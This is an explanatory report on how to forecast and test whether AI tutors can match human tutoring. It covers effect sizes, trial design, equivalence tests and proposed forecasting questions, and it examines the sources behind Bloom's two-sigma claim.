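# Forecasting whether AI tutors can match human one-to-one tutoring

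## What is being forecast and how learning gains are measured

Tutoring means teaching one student, or a very small group, usually in addition to ordinary lessons. An AI tutor is software that teaches a student through conversation, using a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Forecasters are asking whether students will learn as much from an AI tutor as from a human one. Studies measure this as a difference in test scores, and interpreting that difference requires some statistical terms.

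### Human tutors, AI tutors and earlier software

A 13-year-old solving 3(x + 2) = 15 might write 3x + 2 = 15. A good human tutor notices that she multiplied only the first term, asks her what the 3 applies to, waits for her answer, and then picks another problem to see whether she has understood. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) describes how a skilled tutor diagnoses gaps in understanding, gives feedback on them, makes the student respond and adapts to the response. *Tutoring*, a research review by Loeb and Robinson, reports that a lasting relationship with one tutor also helps keep students engaged.

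For about forty years, developers have tried to build a substitute for human tutors. Their earlier products, intelligent tutoring systems, take students through a planned sequence of problems and display hints that people wrote in advance. If the developers foresaw the mistake 3x + 2 = 15, they could write an excellent hint about brackets, but a student who makes an unforeseen mistake gets only a general hint or a red cross. Asher and colleagues call this the authoring problem. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) note in *One Click Away* that such software adjusts the order and pace of practice but cannot discuss with a student why an answer is wrong.

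An AI tutor composes its reply on the spot. *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026) reports that a language model can write a hint from only the problem and the student's current attempt, without records of past students or a model solution. Such hints are somewhat less reliable because nobody checks them before the student reads them. The same review cites a 2025 evaluation that found hints for logic proofs were 75% accurate. Models have improved since, though errors probably remain. In summer 2026, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) let students dispute the answers to practice problems that AI tutors had written. With the worst-rated model, students disputed about 11% of the mathematics problems they answered, though a dispute is not a confirmed error.

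*StudentBench* also illustrates how little software an AI tutor needs. The researchers gave each language model one set of instructions for planning a lesson and writing problems, another for the live conversation, and the mistakes the student had made on a first test. With only these, the model tutored for an hour. By contrast, Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the non-profit Khan Academy, is a chat window beside Khan Academy's exercises, and its developers set it up to reply with hints and questions instead of answers.

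Most AI tutors are designed to respond only when a student types something, and a student who doesn't know she has made a mistake has no reason to ask for help. A human tutor who sees her mistakenly write 3x + 2 = 15 will speak up without being asked. AI tutors can be designed to do this too. Asher and colleagues built one that opens a conversation after each attempt and works through any error with the student.

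This report distinguishes AI tutors from older tutoring software by whether a large language model carries on the teaching conversation. The distinction is not always clear. AutoTutor, an intelligent tutoring system that predates large language models, already held a dialogue with students, using questions, hints and feedback. Khanmigo is part of a practice platform that uses earlier test scores to match exercises to each student's level, so a school trial of Khanmigo usually tests both together.

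### What each kind of tutoring costs

Saga Education, a tutoring provider in Chicago, trains its tutors for 100 hours and has them meet two students at a time for 45 minutes a day. The programme costs $3,500 to $4,300 per student a year, according to Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring*. *Personalized Learning Initiative Interim Report* (Bhatt, Chau and colleagues, 2025) puts the average cost in eight American school systems at about $2,000 per student for programmes that mostly had three or four students to a tutor, and about $1,200 for lower-cost models, most of which doubled the group size and added practice software.

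Khan Academy's *Find the best plans for your schools* lists a price of $10 per student a year, including Khanmigo, for schools that buy up to 1,000 licences. Oreopoulos and Low estimate about $15 per student for the programme they studied in Tennessee. At those prices, a school system would pay $10,000 to $15,000 for software for 1,000 students, compared with $1.2 million for the cheaper human programmes and around $4 million for Saga's. This comparison slightly understates the cost of using the software, because it leaves out the pay of the teacher or specialist who led the Tennessee sessions, whom the district was paying anyway. The gap per session is narrower for the most expensive models. Northcutt and colleagues found average computing costs of between 7 cents and $21.24 per session, which they compared with a reference rate of $75 an hour for a human tutor.

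Human tutoring is difficult to provide partly because of money, but Oreopoulos and Low also point to persistent trouble in finding staff and in keeping programmes true to their design as they grow. An AI tutor that matched a human one would remove most of those problems. An AI tutor with a third of the effect at a hundredth of the price might be very good value, but it would not match human tutoring, so a forecaster has to distinguish value for money from equal learning.

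### Effect sizes and percentiles

One study may use a test with 20 questions and another a state examination scored from 200 to 800. To put results on one scale, researchers convert them to effect sizes:

effect size = (average score with the tutor − average score without) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out the scores are. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of students fall within one SD of the average. In an invented trial of 400 students, half get a tutor for a year. At the end, the tutored students average 63 points and the others 60, and the SD is 10. The effect size is (63 − 60) ÷ 10, or 0.3 SD.

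Percentiles make that easier to picture. A student at the 50th percentile scores higher than half of all students. If her score rises by 0.3 SD and no one else's changes, she passes about 12 of every 100 students and ends near the 62nd percentile. The *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from the What Works Clearinghouse, the US government's service for reviewing education research, calls this gain by the average student the "improvement index". The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

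| Effect size | Start at the 50th percentile, end near | Start at the 10th percentile, end near |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 54th | 12th |
| 0.3 SD | 62nd | 16th |
| 1 SD | 84th | 39th |
| 2 SD | 98th | 76th |

The right-hand column is included because many tutoring programmes serve students who are behind. Few students score near the bottom of the curve, so a gain of 1 SD or less moves a weak student past fewer others than the same gain would for an average student. A gain of 2 SD moves the weak student past more others, because it takes them across the whole crowded middle of the curve.

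Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, found a median effect of 0.10 SD across 747 randomized trials of education programmes. An effect of 0.3 SD is three times that. By about age ten, students gain 0.4 SD or less in an entire school year. An old rule of thumb from psychology puts 0.3 SD nearer "small" than "medium", but Kraft argues that the rule is misleading because effects it labels small are large compared with what most programmes achieve in real schools.

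In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed that one-to-one tutoring raises achievement by two standard deviations (SD) (bottom row of the table). People call this the two-sigma claim because the Greek letter sigma stands for standard deviation. Later estimates are much smaller, averaging roughly 0.3 to 0.4 SD.

One SD can represent different amounts of learning, however, because the same gain gives a smaller effect size when divided by a larger spread of scores. Kraft describes a tutoring programme whose effect was 0.23 SD when measured against the spread in the comparison group and 0.19 SD against the national spread. The differences are larger for reading tests in poorer countries. In *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes*, Rossiter, Evans and colleagues (2026) found that one extra word read per minute corresponded to anywhere from 0.03 to 0.55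 SD, depending on the study.

### Trials and their margins of error

The three-point difference in the invented trial measures the tutor's effect only if the two groups were alike to begin with. If students had chosen whether to be tutored, the keener ones might have signed up and averaged 62 even without a tutor, in which case the tutor would have added one point rather than three. A randomized trial avoids this problem by choosing at random which 200 students get the tutor, so keenness, prior knowledge and family income even out between the groups, apart from chance differences.

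Researchers express the margin of error due to chance as a confidence interval. For the invented trial, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.5 SD, which means the average student may have moved to anywhere from the 54th to the 69th percentile. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. With 100 students instead of 400, the interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.7 SD, and researchers could hardly tell a useless tutor from an excellent one. A small trial that finds "no significant difference" between an AI tutor and a human tutor is therefore weak evidence that they are equally good.

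Schools often can't randomly assign individual students, because a teacher may not be able to run two kinds of lesson in one room and friends share passwords. Researchers instead randomly assign whole classes, grades or schools. Oreopoulos and Low, for example, assigned 53 grades in 18 schools.

Assigning whole classes makes a trial less precise than assigning the same number of students individually, because classmates share a teacher and tend to score alike. Suppose 1,000 students sit in 40 classes of 25, and differences between classes account for 15% of the variation in scores. The standard correction divides the number of students by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.15, or 4.6, so the trial is about as precise as one that assigned 217 students individually. An effect of 0.3 SD would then have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.57, compared with 0.18 to 0.42 if all 1,000 students had been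 assigned individually. Adjusting for students' earlier scores recovers some of the lost precision.

Researchers also combine trials into a pooled estimate, an average that gives more weight to the more precise results. Suppose a second invented trial, with 1,600 students, finds an effect of 0.1 SD. It has four times as many students as the first, so it gets four times the weight, and the pooled estimate is (0.3 + 4 × 0.1) ÷ 5, or 0.14 SD, rather than the plain average of 0.2. If the true effect differs from place to place, the usual methods make the weights more equal. A pooled estimate can hide such differences, and Bhatt and colleagues warn that theirs covers considerable variation between school systems.

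### The offer and the use of a tutor

Some students who win the lottery never use the tutor. Suppose that only 120 of the 200 students offered the tutor in the first invented trial, or 60%, ever worked with it. The difference of 0.3 SD is the effect of the offer, averaged over all 200 students, including the 80 who never used the tutor. If the offer had no effect on those 80, and nobody in the other group got a tutor, then the effect on users is 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 0.5 SD.

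Dividing by the share who took part gives the effect on users and keeps the benefit of the lottery. Comparing the 120 directly with everyone else would lose that benefit, because students who turn up differ from students who don't.

A parent who will make sure the child attends may care about the 0.5 SD effect on users. A school district needs the effect of the offer, which can change even if the tutor stays the same. If only 20% of students in the next district use the tutor, and they gain as much as users did in the first, the effect of the offer falls to 0.1 SD. Loeb and Robinson observe that nearly all the students assigned to tutoring in many early trials took part, so the effect of the offer was close to the effect on users. Take-up is often much lower for AI tutors and other voluntary programmes, so comparing an AI tutor's effect on users with the effect of offering a human programme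 favours the AI tutor.

### Narrow and broad tests

A narrow test covers only the material taught in a study, and the researchers often write it themselves. A broad test is a third party's standardized exam of a whole subject. The same gain in knowledge can produce a much smaller effect on a broad test. For example, a tutor might teach fractions for six weeks. On a 20-question fractions test, the tutored students average 12 right answers and the other students average 10. The standard deviation (SD) is 4, so the effect is 0.5 SD. The state mathematics test has 60 questions, six of them about fractions. The same ten-percentage-point improvement on those six questions adds an average of 0.6 right answers. With a standard deviation of 12, the effect is 0.05 SD.

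Real gaps are usually smaller than tenfold, partly because skills carry over from one topic to another. Kraft reports that effects on specialized tests written by researchers are often two to four times as large as effects on broad state tests.

With AI tutors, it also matters whether students took the test unaided. A student who gets nine of ten problems right with the chat window open, and five of ten on paper the next day, has shown that she can do five on her own. Northcutt and colleagues tested their students without the AI for this reason, and scores from practice sessions with the tutor on can't replace such a test.

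## Stating the question so that it can be settled

Suppose an AI tutor teaches an hour of algebra as well as a good human tutor does, but half the students have stopped opening it by November. At the end of that first hour the two tutors are level. On the state test in June, a school that offered the AI tutor is well behind one that offered human tutoring. Whether the AI tutor "matched" the human one depends on which of at least four things a forecaster means:

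- A: Students learn as much from an hour with an AI tutor as from an hour with a human tutor, judging by an unaided test straight afterwards.
- B: Students who had an AI tutor do as well as those who had a human tutor on an unaided test months later.
- C: Offering an AI tutor for a school year, at scale, raises scores on a broad test as much as offering human tutoring does.
- D: An AI tutor raises scores by 2 SD, the figure in the two-sigma claim.

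A student may do well ten minutes after a tutor leads them through every step but remember little by spring, so an AI tutor could pass A and fail B. D requires a far larger effect than real human tutors have, so an AI tutor could match them on A, B and C and still fall far short of D. Education Next points out that a gain as large as D requires on the SAT, a US college entrance exam, could turn an average student into a potential Rhodes Scholar.

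### Testing whether two tutors are equal

No trial can show that two tutors are exactly equal, since every measured difference has a margin of error. Researchers can show that the difference is too small to matter, provided they decide beforehand how small that is. An equivalence test works like this:

1. Choose a margin, meaning the largest difference that would not matter. Northcutt and colleagues, for example, chose 0.25 SD in either direction.
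2. Run the trial and calculate the difference between the AI tutor and the human tutor, with a 90% confidence interval.
3. Check whether the whole interval lies inside the margin. If it does, the tutors are equivalent by that standard. If any part sticks out, the trial has not shown equivalence.

The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because the procedure combines two tests. One rules out that the AI tutor is worse by more than the margin, and the other rules out that it is better by more than the margin. Each test has a 5% risk of error, and cutting 5% off each end leaves 90%.

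An ordinary significance test instead assumes that there is no difference and checks whether the data contradict that assumption, which data from a small trial rarely do. The invented trials in this table all use a margin of 0.10 SD, and a minus sign means that the AI tutor did worse.

| Students per group | Difference (SD) | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
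| 50 | −0.20 | −0.53 to 0.13 | No | Not shown | Not shown |
| 2,000 | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.03 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | −0.04 | −0.06 to −0.02 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2,000 | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 | Yes | Not shown | Yes |

With 50 students per group, the difference is not statistically significant, but the AI tutor could still be half a standard deviation worse. The difference is statistically significant with 10,000 students per group, but the AI tutor is worse by so little that the two still count as equivalent.

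The last column is for a non-inferiority test, which checks only the lower end of the interval. A trial passes if it rules out the AI tutor being worse by more than the margin, however much better it may be. In the bottom row, the AI tutor fails the equivalence test because it outperformed human tutors by too much. That shouldn't resolve a question about matching human tutors as No, so the versions of A, B and C below use the non-inferiority test. Any trial that passes an equivalence test also passes this one.

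Both tests can mislead if the margin is too wide. Suppose human tutoring adds 0.30 SD compared with no tutoring, and an AI tutor adds 0.10. The AI tutor is 0.20 SD behind, so the two would count as equivalent in a large enough trial with a margin of 0.25 SD, even though the AI tutor delivers a third of the benefit. If the human tutors in a trial have no effect, an AI tutor with no effect will match them. A good trial therefore includes a group with no tutor, and a sensible question also sets a minimum share of the human benefit that the AI tutor must deliver.

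### How many students a trial needs

Power is the chance that a trial passes the test when it ought to. With *n* students in each group, assigned individually, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its chance error) is √(2/*n*) SD. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so the estimate has to fall at least that far inside the margin. If the true difference is zero, 80% of estimates fall within 1.282 standard errors of zero. For 80% power, then, the margin must equal 1.645 + 1.282 standard errors, which gives

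*n* per group = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ margin² ≈ 17.13 ÷ margin²

A margin of 0.25 SD requires 17.13 ÷ 0.0625, or about 274 students per group, and a margin of 0.10 SD requires 17.13 ÷ 0.01, or about 1,713. A non-inferiority test at the same 5% risk needs fewer, about 198 and 1,237, because chance can make it fail in only one direction.

These numbers assume the two tutors are equally effective. If the AI tutor is actually 0.05 SD less effective, a gap most schools would accept, a trial with 1,713 students per group and a margin of 0.10 SD has about a 43% chance of passing either test. A forecaster who believes AI tutors are nearly as good as human ones should therefore still expect many trials to fail.

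Randomizing by class requires many more students, because classmates tend to score alike. The correction factor was 4.6 in the earlier example of classes of 25. With that factor, the trial with a margin of 0.25 needs about 1,260 students (50 classes) per group, and the trial with a margin of 0.10 needs about 7,880 students (315 classes) per group. If earlier test scores account for half the variation both within and between classes, adjusting for them halves the required numbers of students and classes.

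Students who share a human tutor also form a cluster. If five human tutors taught three hundred students, researchers would learn a good deal about those five tutors but much less about human tutors in general.

This makes a direct test of question C very expensive. At the $2,000 per student that Bhatt and colleagues report for small-group programmes, a year of human tutoring for 7,880 students would cost nearly $16 million. A more practical test would compare AI tutors with a benchmark drawn from existing trials of human tutoring. It would be less reliable, because the students, tests and schools in those trials differ from the ones in trials of AI tutors.

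### Existing forecasting questions

Searches of the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold in early December 2026 found no question on AI tutoring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which gives highlights from one survey of the institute's expert panel, has none either. Its closest item is about whether AI will make people better or worse at solving problems over the next 20 years. About 73% of experts expected people to get better, compared with 49% of the public. The item is useful as an opinion poll, but nobody could settle it in 2046 because its wording includes no test and no minimum change.

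Manifold's nearest question, *Any study (n>1000) shows reduction in unassisted problem-solving among heavy AI users*, is worded much more carefully. It resolves Yes if, by the end of 2026, a public study with more than 1,000 participants reports that heavy AI users did significantly worse at solving problems without AI. The criteria define unassisted work and exclude self-reported decline.

The criteria are still too easy to meet, because a single study is enough and the harm can be of any size. If AI use did no harm and 20 qualifying studies looked for it, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would report statistically significant harm. Studies without random assignment also count, even though students who rely heavily on AI may have been weaker to begin with.

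The same question also resolves No if nobody runs a suitable study. With the market at 45%, one trader bet on No, arguing that 1,000 participants is a high bar and that no such study would take place. The price therefore mixes beliefs about AI with beliefs about whether researchers will run such a study. It would be better to annul the question if no study qualifies and to forecast the chance of a qualifying study separately.

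Some Metaculus questions have clear resolution criteria but no connection to tutoring. *What will be the average NAEP long-term trend mathematics score* concerns American nine-year-olds' scores in 2029 on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a national test. *Will average NAEP reading and math scores across 4th and 8th grades* (2023) concerned the change from 2022 to 2024 and resolved No. Published national averages are hard to dispute, but they change for many reasons, so a rise by 2029 would be very weak evidence about AI tutors.

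Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* is a good model for choosing who decides the answer. The question, copied from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, relies on a named study from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. If that study is unsuitable, a panel of experts appointed by the institute picks a similar one.

Forecasts of a specific trial's result can be informative. *Forecasting Social Science* examined 100 research projects that had collected forecasts on a dedicated platform between 2020 and 2024. Among the 66 with results, the average forecast predicted the actual effect fairly well, but forecasters tended to overestimate it. Someone forecasting an AI tutoring trial should probably lower their first guess slightly.

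### The four questions in full

All four questions share some terms. The subject is mathematics, the students are aged 11 to 18 and at school, and the trial is randomized. Only results first published between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030 count. A panel of three researchers, named by the organizers before the question opens, decides the answer by majority. Panel members run education trials and have no stake in a tutoring company. If a trial tested several AI tutors, the panel uses the comparison that the trial's researchers named as their main one before seeing the results, because the best of a dozen tutors will look good partly by luck.

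| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | One hour | At least 10 hours in a term | A school year, offered to 1,000 students or more | At least a term, in a trial of 500 students or more |
| Comparison | A one-to-one human tutor for the same time, plus a group with no tutor | As for A | Ordinary schooling; the panel then compares the effect with a human benchmark | Ordinary lessons with no tutor |
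| Test | Unaided, the same day, on the material taught | As for A, but at least three months after the last session | Broad and unaided | Broad and unaided |
| Minimum result | 90% interval for AI minus human wholly above −0.25 SD | The same, above −0.15 SD | 90% interval for the AI tutor's effect wholly above the benchmark minus 0.10 SD | An estimate of at least 2 SD |
| Evidence that counts | Pooled estimate of all qualifying trials, or the only one | As for A | Pooled estimate of at least two trials | Any one trial |

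For A, B and C, the AI tutor's estimated gain over no tutoring must also be at least three quarters of the human tutor's, and the human tutor's gain must be clearly above zero. The panel annuls these questions if too few trials qualify. D resolves No if no trial reaches 2 SD by the deadline.

Before the question opens, the panel fixes the benchmark for C as the average effect of offering human tutoring in programmes of similar size. C must also specify that it measures the effect of the offer, because looser wording would allow two answers from one trial. Oreopoulos and Low, for example, report 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year for the offer and 0.14 SD for a full year of active participation. D can use the effect on users, which gives the two-sigma claim its best chance. A single trial is enough for D because, with 500 students, luck could not raise a true effect of 0.3 SD to a measured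 2 SD. D requires a broad test because a narrow one might inflate the effect that much.

In all four questions, a teacher may supervise the room and encourage students to take part, but nobody may write, edit or approve the AI tutor's messages. This rule excludes some of the best-known trials. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 British students in which expert tutors supervised the AI and revised its messages where they saw fit. The tutors approved 74.4% of messages without edits, according to *Launched*, an announcement by Eedi, whose mathematics platform hosted the trial. This arrangement may work very well, but it requires a human tutor for every conversation.

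Eedi's next trial comes close to question C but would not settle it. It has 1,525 students in ten British secondary schools, with human tutors for one group and AI tutors for two. *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (Brazão, 2026), the trial's public registration, lists the main outcome as the change on STAR Maths, a broad test. But the trial lasts only 12 weeks, and a human reviews every AI message. If the four groups are equal, each has about 380 students. If researchers also assigned students individually, the trial has 80% power to show equivalence within about 0.21 SD, or within a smaller margin after adjusting for starting scores. Eedi planned to share results in summer 2026, but none appear to be public as of early December.

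Two other registered trials will produce evidence on AI tutors in schools. *NUMI* will assign roughly 1,500 to 2,100 students in Tennessee to have an AI tutor or not, but it redraws the groups each trimester, so it can't measure the effect of a full year of tutoring. *Bridging the Gap* runs from September 2026 to June 2027, with Star Maths as its main outcome. It could count towards C if it offers the AI tutor to at least 1,000 students and nobody vets the messages.

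## Checking the two-sigma claim against its sources

Question D takes its bar of 2 SD from "The 2 Sigma Problem", a 1984 article by Benjamin Bloom of the University of Chicago. His evidence came from two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. The tutored students in their experiments did finish about 2 SD ahead, but the test covered three weeks' work, and the students received a good deal besides tutoring.

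### Bloom's graph and table

The article's famous graph compares ordinary whole-class teaching, tutoring and mastery learning. In mastery learning, students take a quiz, get help with whatever they missed and take another quiz until they reach a set score. Paul von Hippel, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, traced the claim to its sources for Education Next. He found that Bloom drew the graph's smooth curves by hand to illustrate a 2 SD effect and didn't plot actual scores.

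A table in the same article lists tutoring first among teaching methods, with an effect of 2.00 SD. Bloom wrote that he had adapted his figures from a paper Herbert Walberg had published a month earlier. Walberg had summarized early meta-analyses, which produce pooled estimates. Most of the methods in each table are missing from the other, but where they overlap, Bloom's figures are usually Walberg's after rounding, with tutoring the largest exception.

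| Method | Walberg (SD) | Bloom (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| Cooperative learning | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Higher-order questions | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Teacher expectations | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Tutoring | 0.40 | 2.00 for "tutorial instruction"; 0.40 for "peer and cross-age remedial tutoring" |

Bloom kept Walberg's 0.40 but gave it a narrower label, which von Hippel finds puzzling, though the label may have been fair. In *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Kulik and Fletcher (2016) report that a 1982 review by Kulik, Peter Cohen and Chen-Lin Kulik covered 65 studies of peer tutoring and found an average effect of 0.40 SD. If Walberg took his number from that review, it did mostly describe students teaching other students, and Bloom could reasonably expect more from trained adults. But nothing in Walberg's paper supported 2.00, for which Bloom relied on the two dissertations.

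### What Anania and Burke did

Burke (1980), in *Students' Potential for Learning Contrasted Under Tutorial and Group Approaches to Instruction*, started from the idea that a class teacher's attention is too divided to meet each student's needs. Errors then pile up, and students achieve far less than they could. Burke and Anania tested this by randomly assigning students in grades 4, 5 and 8, roughly ages 9 to 14, to three kinds of teaching:

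- Whole-class teaching, with one quiz at the end of each unit and no retest.
- Mastery learning, with class lessons followed by quizzes, corrections and retests.
- Tutoring, with every lesson coming from a tutor, plus quizzes, corrections and retests.

The fourth and fifth graders learned probability and the eighth graders learned cartography, topics Anania and Burke picked because they were new to the students. No More Marking's *Bloom's famous 2 sigma tutoring paper is incredibly misleading*, a critique that draws on one of the dissertations, describes eleven 40-minute lessons over three weeks, with a test immediately afterwards. Nobody checked whether the gains lasted, so even an exact replication of the result with an AI tutor would leave question B open.

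In five of the two dissertations' six experiments, each tutor worked with three students at a time rather than one, according to a 2011 review by the computer scientist Kurt VanLehn that the blog Isegoria quotes. For at least one of the dissertations, this was because the researcher could not recruit enough tutors for two of the grades, No More Marking reports. The only one-to-one experiment, the third of Anania's, had an effect of 1.95 SD. The groups of three also gained close to 2 SD, so having a tutor to oneself was probably not what mattered most.

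The experiments were small, though their exact group sizes are hard to determine. No More Marking says only that there were "a couple of hundred students in total". If one dissertation had 200 students, spread evenly over three grades and three kinds of teaching, each group would have about 22 students, and a measured effect of 2 SD would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 2.7. The real interval would be wider, because students in a class share a teacher. Even so, chance is a poor explanation for the result, since the effect was near 2 SD in all six experiments.

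### How much of the gain came from tutoring

The mastery-learning students, who received no tutoring, scored about 1.1 SD above the whole-class group on the final test. Von Hippel subtracts this from 2 SD and credits the remaining 0.9 SD to tutoring. Neither effect is unusual for a narrow test. Meta-analyses put the effect of testing and feedback on such tests at 0.73 to 0.96 SD, and the 1982 review by Cohen, Kulik and Kulik found an average of 0.84 SD for tutoring.

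The subtraction is only approximate, partly because the sources give different numbers. Kulik and Fletcher put the gain from mastery learning at 1.2 SD, which leaves 0.8, while VanLehn puts it at about 1.0, which leaves about 1.0. With 22 students per group, the 0.9 SD gap in a single experiment would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 1.5, though averaging six experiments would narrow it considerably.

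A larger problem is that, as Kulik and Fletcher point out, neither Anania nor Burke tested tutoring without mastery learning. Suppose a tutor who gave no corrective quizzes would have added 0.5 SD. Mastery learning alone added 1.1 SD, so the separate gains would total 1.6 SD, and the other 0.4 SD of the combined 2.0 SD gain would come from using the two methods together. If the tutor alone would have added 1.5 SD, the two methods would instead overlap by 0.6 SD. The experimental results are consistent with both possibilities. The 0.9 SD is the gain from adding a tutor to mastery learning, and the gain from adding a tutor to ordinary lessons could be quite different.

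It is also unclear whether tutored students had to reach the same score as the mastery-learning class. VanLehn, citing Anania's dissertation, says the pass mark was 90% for tutored students and 80% for the class, and argues that this difference alone could explain why tutoring came out ahead. Von Hippel instead gives the marks as 80% in Anania's study and 90% in Burke's. If VanLehn is right, some of the 0.9 SD came from a stricter standard that a class teacher could also have set. A 1990 meta-analysis by Kulik and colleagues makes that plausible. According to Nintil's *On Bloom's two sigma problem*, it found that programmes with a pass mark above 90% had clearly better results than those with a mark in the 80s.

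The retests mattered. Bloom wrote that "the need for corrective work under tutoring is very small", but Anania's figures contradict this. Tutored students scored 11 percentage points higher on the retest than on the original quiz in the first week, 20 points higher in the second and 30 in the third. Some of that rise may be luck, because students who retake a quiz after a bad score tend to do better anyway. But gains of 20 or 30 points are too large to treat the corrective work as minor.

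Corrections and retests also took time. Burke reported that tutored students got about an hour more teaching a week than the whole-class group. Eleven 40-minute lessons over three weeks come to about two and a half hours a week, so if Burke used that timetable, the tutored students had roughly 40% more teaching. The mastery-learning students also spent time on corrections, so the subtraction probably removes part of this advantage, though how much depends on how long each group spent on them.

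The 0.9 SD still includes any effect of tutor training, because only the tutors received it. They learned to give step-by-step explanations with plenty of examples, ask leading questions, summarize often and praise progress. Anania and Burke did not give any class teachers the same training, so they could not compare trained teachers with trained tutors. But the tutors were undergraduates studying education, and their training consisted of daily meetings with the researcher for one week before the lessons began. It is therefore hard to attribute the 2 SD to extraordinary tutors.

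Finally, the tutored students did not attend class. Most real programmes add tutoring to ordinary lessons, and Cohen, Kulik and Kulik found that tutoring was about 50% more effective when it replaced lessons than when it supplemented them. An AI tutor that students use for half an hour a week alongside their normal mathematics lessons is very different from what Anania and Burke tested.

### What a broad test might have shown

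All three groups took the same final test, so its narrow scope does not bias the comparison between them. But it makes every difference look large, especially because these students started with no knowledge of the material and could improve very quickly.

The measured effect of mastery learning can depend heavily on the type of test. Nintil reports that the 1990 meta-analysis found an average effect of about 0.5 SD on tests written by teachers or researchers, but only 0.08 SD on standardized tests. Education researcher Robert Slavin had found a similar pattern in 1987 after discarding weaker studies. When both groups had equal teaching time, the median effect was about 0.25 SD on tests tied closely to the lessons and about zero on broader ones.

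Bloom replied to Slavin that most of those studies had left out an essential part of the method, in which students help one another with corrections. He also preferred tests written by teachers, because they cover exactly what the lessons set out to teach. That preference is reasonable for judging whether a lesson worked, but such tests don't help a school district predict its state test results. By Nintil's account, the two men eventually agreed that Bloom's form of mastery learning has no effect on standardized tests, and that its effects are far below 1 SD in studies lasting at least four weeks, which excludes Anania's and Burke's three-week experiments.

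A rough conversion connects the 2 SD to the much smaller effects in later trials. Kraft's rule is that narrow tests often give effects two to four times as large as broad ones, so 0.9 SD on a narrow test would be about 0.2 to 0.45 SD on a broad one. Dividing by another 1.5, for tutoring that supplements lessons instead of replacing them, gives 0.15 to 0.3 SD. This is what similar tutoring might do over a longer period and a whole subject, not in three weeks on one topic. The conversion suggests that Anania's and Burke's results and the later trials can both be right.

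### Whether the claim failed to replicate

People disagree even about whether other researchers have replicated the result. Von Hippel's article describes it as never replicated, while a passage quoted in Nintil's essay says the results "were replicated". Both statements have some basis. Two people ran six experiments between them and got closely matching results, but both were students of the same professor and used much the same design.

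In a direct replication, a new team would repeat the experiment with the same topics, lesson times, quizzes and kinds of teaching. If tutored students then finished only 0.5 SD ahead, the original result would have failed to replicate. No one appears to have tried this. Burke never published his dissertation research, Anania's journal article has only 77 citations, and Bloom did little further work on tutoring before he retired in 1991.

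What later researchers have done is study tutoring in many other forms, and effects of 2 SD are extremely rare:

- In Cohen, Kulik and Kulik's 1982 review, one of 65 studies reached 2 SD. It was a 1972 dissertation in which 32 students received tutoring, so it came before Anania's and Burke's work and cannot be a replication of it.
- In a 2020 review of randomized trials by Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan, none of 96 studies did.
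- In VanLehn's 2011 review, two of ten studies had effects of about 2 SD, and one of those was Anania's one-to-one experiment.

Based on these counts, tutoring does not typically add 2 SD. Anania and Burke may still have measured their own students correctly, because few of the other programmes combined full-time tutoring, repeated quizzes and a test of one new topic.

The difference in design matters less for question D, because D requires a broad test and at least a term of teaching. If the true share of tutoring studies reaching 2 SD were 3%, the chance of finding none among 96 would be only about 5%. A forecaster can therefore treat 3% as a generous upper limit for a single trial of human tutoring. The limit should be lower for a broad test, since narrow tests made 2 SD easier to reach in some of those studies.

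In 1986 Zemira Mevarech, a former student of Bloom's, reported the closest later result to two sigma, from a trial in Israel of mastery learning without tutors. According to Nintil, students whose parents had not gone to high school gained 1.78 SD, and those whose parents had gone to college gained 0.66 SD. Slavin noted that Mevarech had randomly assigned the students but not the teachers, so an unusually good or bad teacher could have affected the result. The teachers using mastery learning may also have concentrated on the concepts in the test.

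### The defence of Bloom and the replies to von Hippel

Von Hippel expected little from two forty-year-old student projects and was surprised by how good they were. Anania and Burke assigned students at random, included a mastery-learning group that lets readers check the claim, and found effects that he calls "real and remarkable". The students in these experiments did improve by 2 SD on the test they took, so Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology and agreed with von Hippel's article, went too far in calling that improvement a chimera.

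Bloom thought a tutor for every child would cost too much. His article's subtitle instead describes a search for methods of group instruction as effective as one-to-one tutoring. Lumen Learning's *In Pursuit of the Holy Grail* quotes his hope for methods that ordinary teachers could learn quickly and use at little extra cost, which he said would be "an educational contribution of the greatest magnitude". That search is still a sound research problem even if the true effect of tutoring is much smaller. But Bloom also presented 2 SD as the effect of tutoring, and people have repeated the number without mentioning the quizzes, the three weeks or the narrow test. Patrinos, Dinarte and colleagues, in *Can Tutoring—and Technology—Finally Solve Bloom’s Two Sigma Problem?*, are more careful than most and credit the gain to tutoring and mastery learning together.

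Nintil goes further. It accepts that tutoring in general probably doesn't reach 2 SD but argues that the best tutors and the best software likely can. That may be true on narrow tests, but Anania's and Burke's experiments support it only weakly because their tutors were undergraduates with a week's training.

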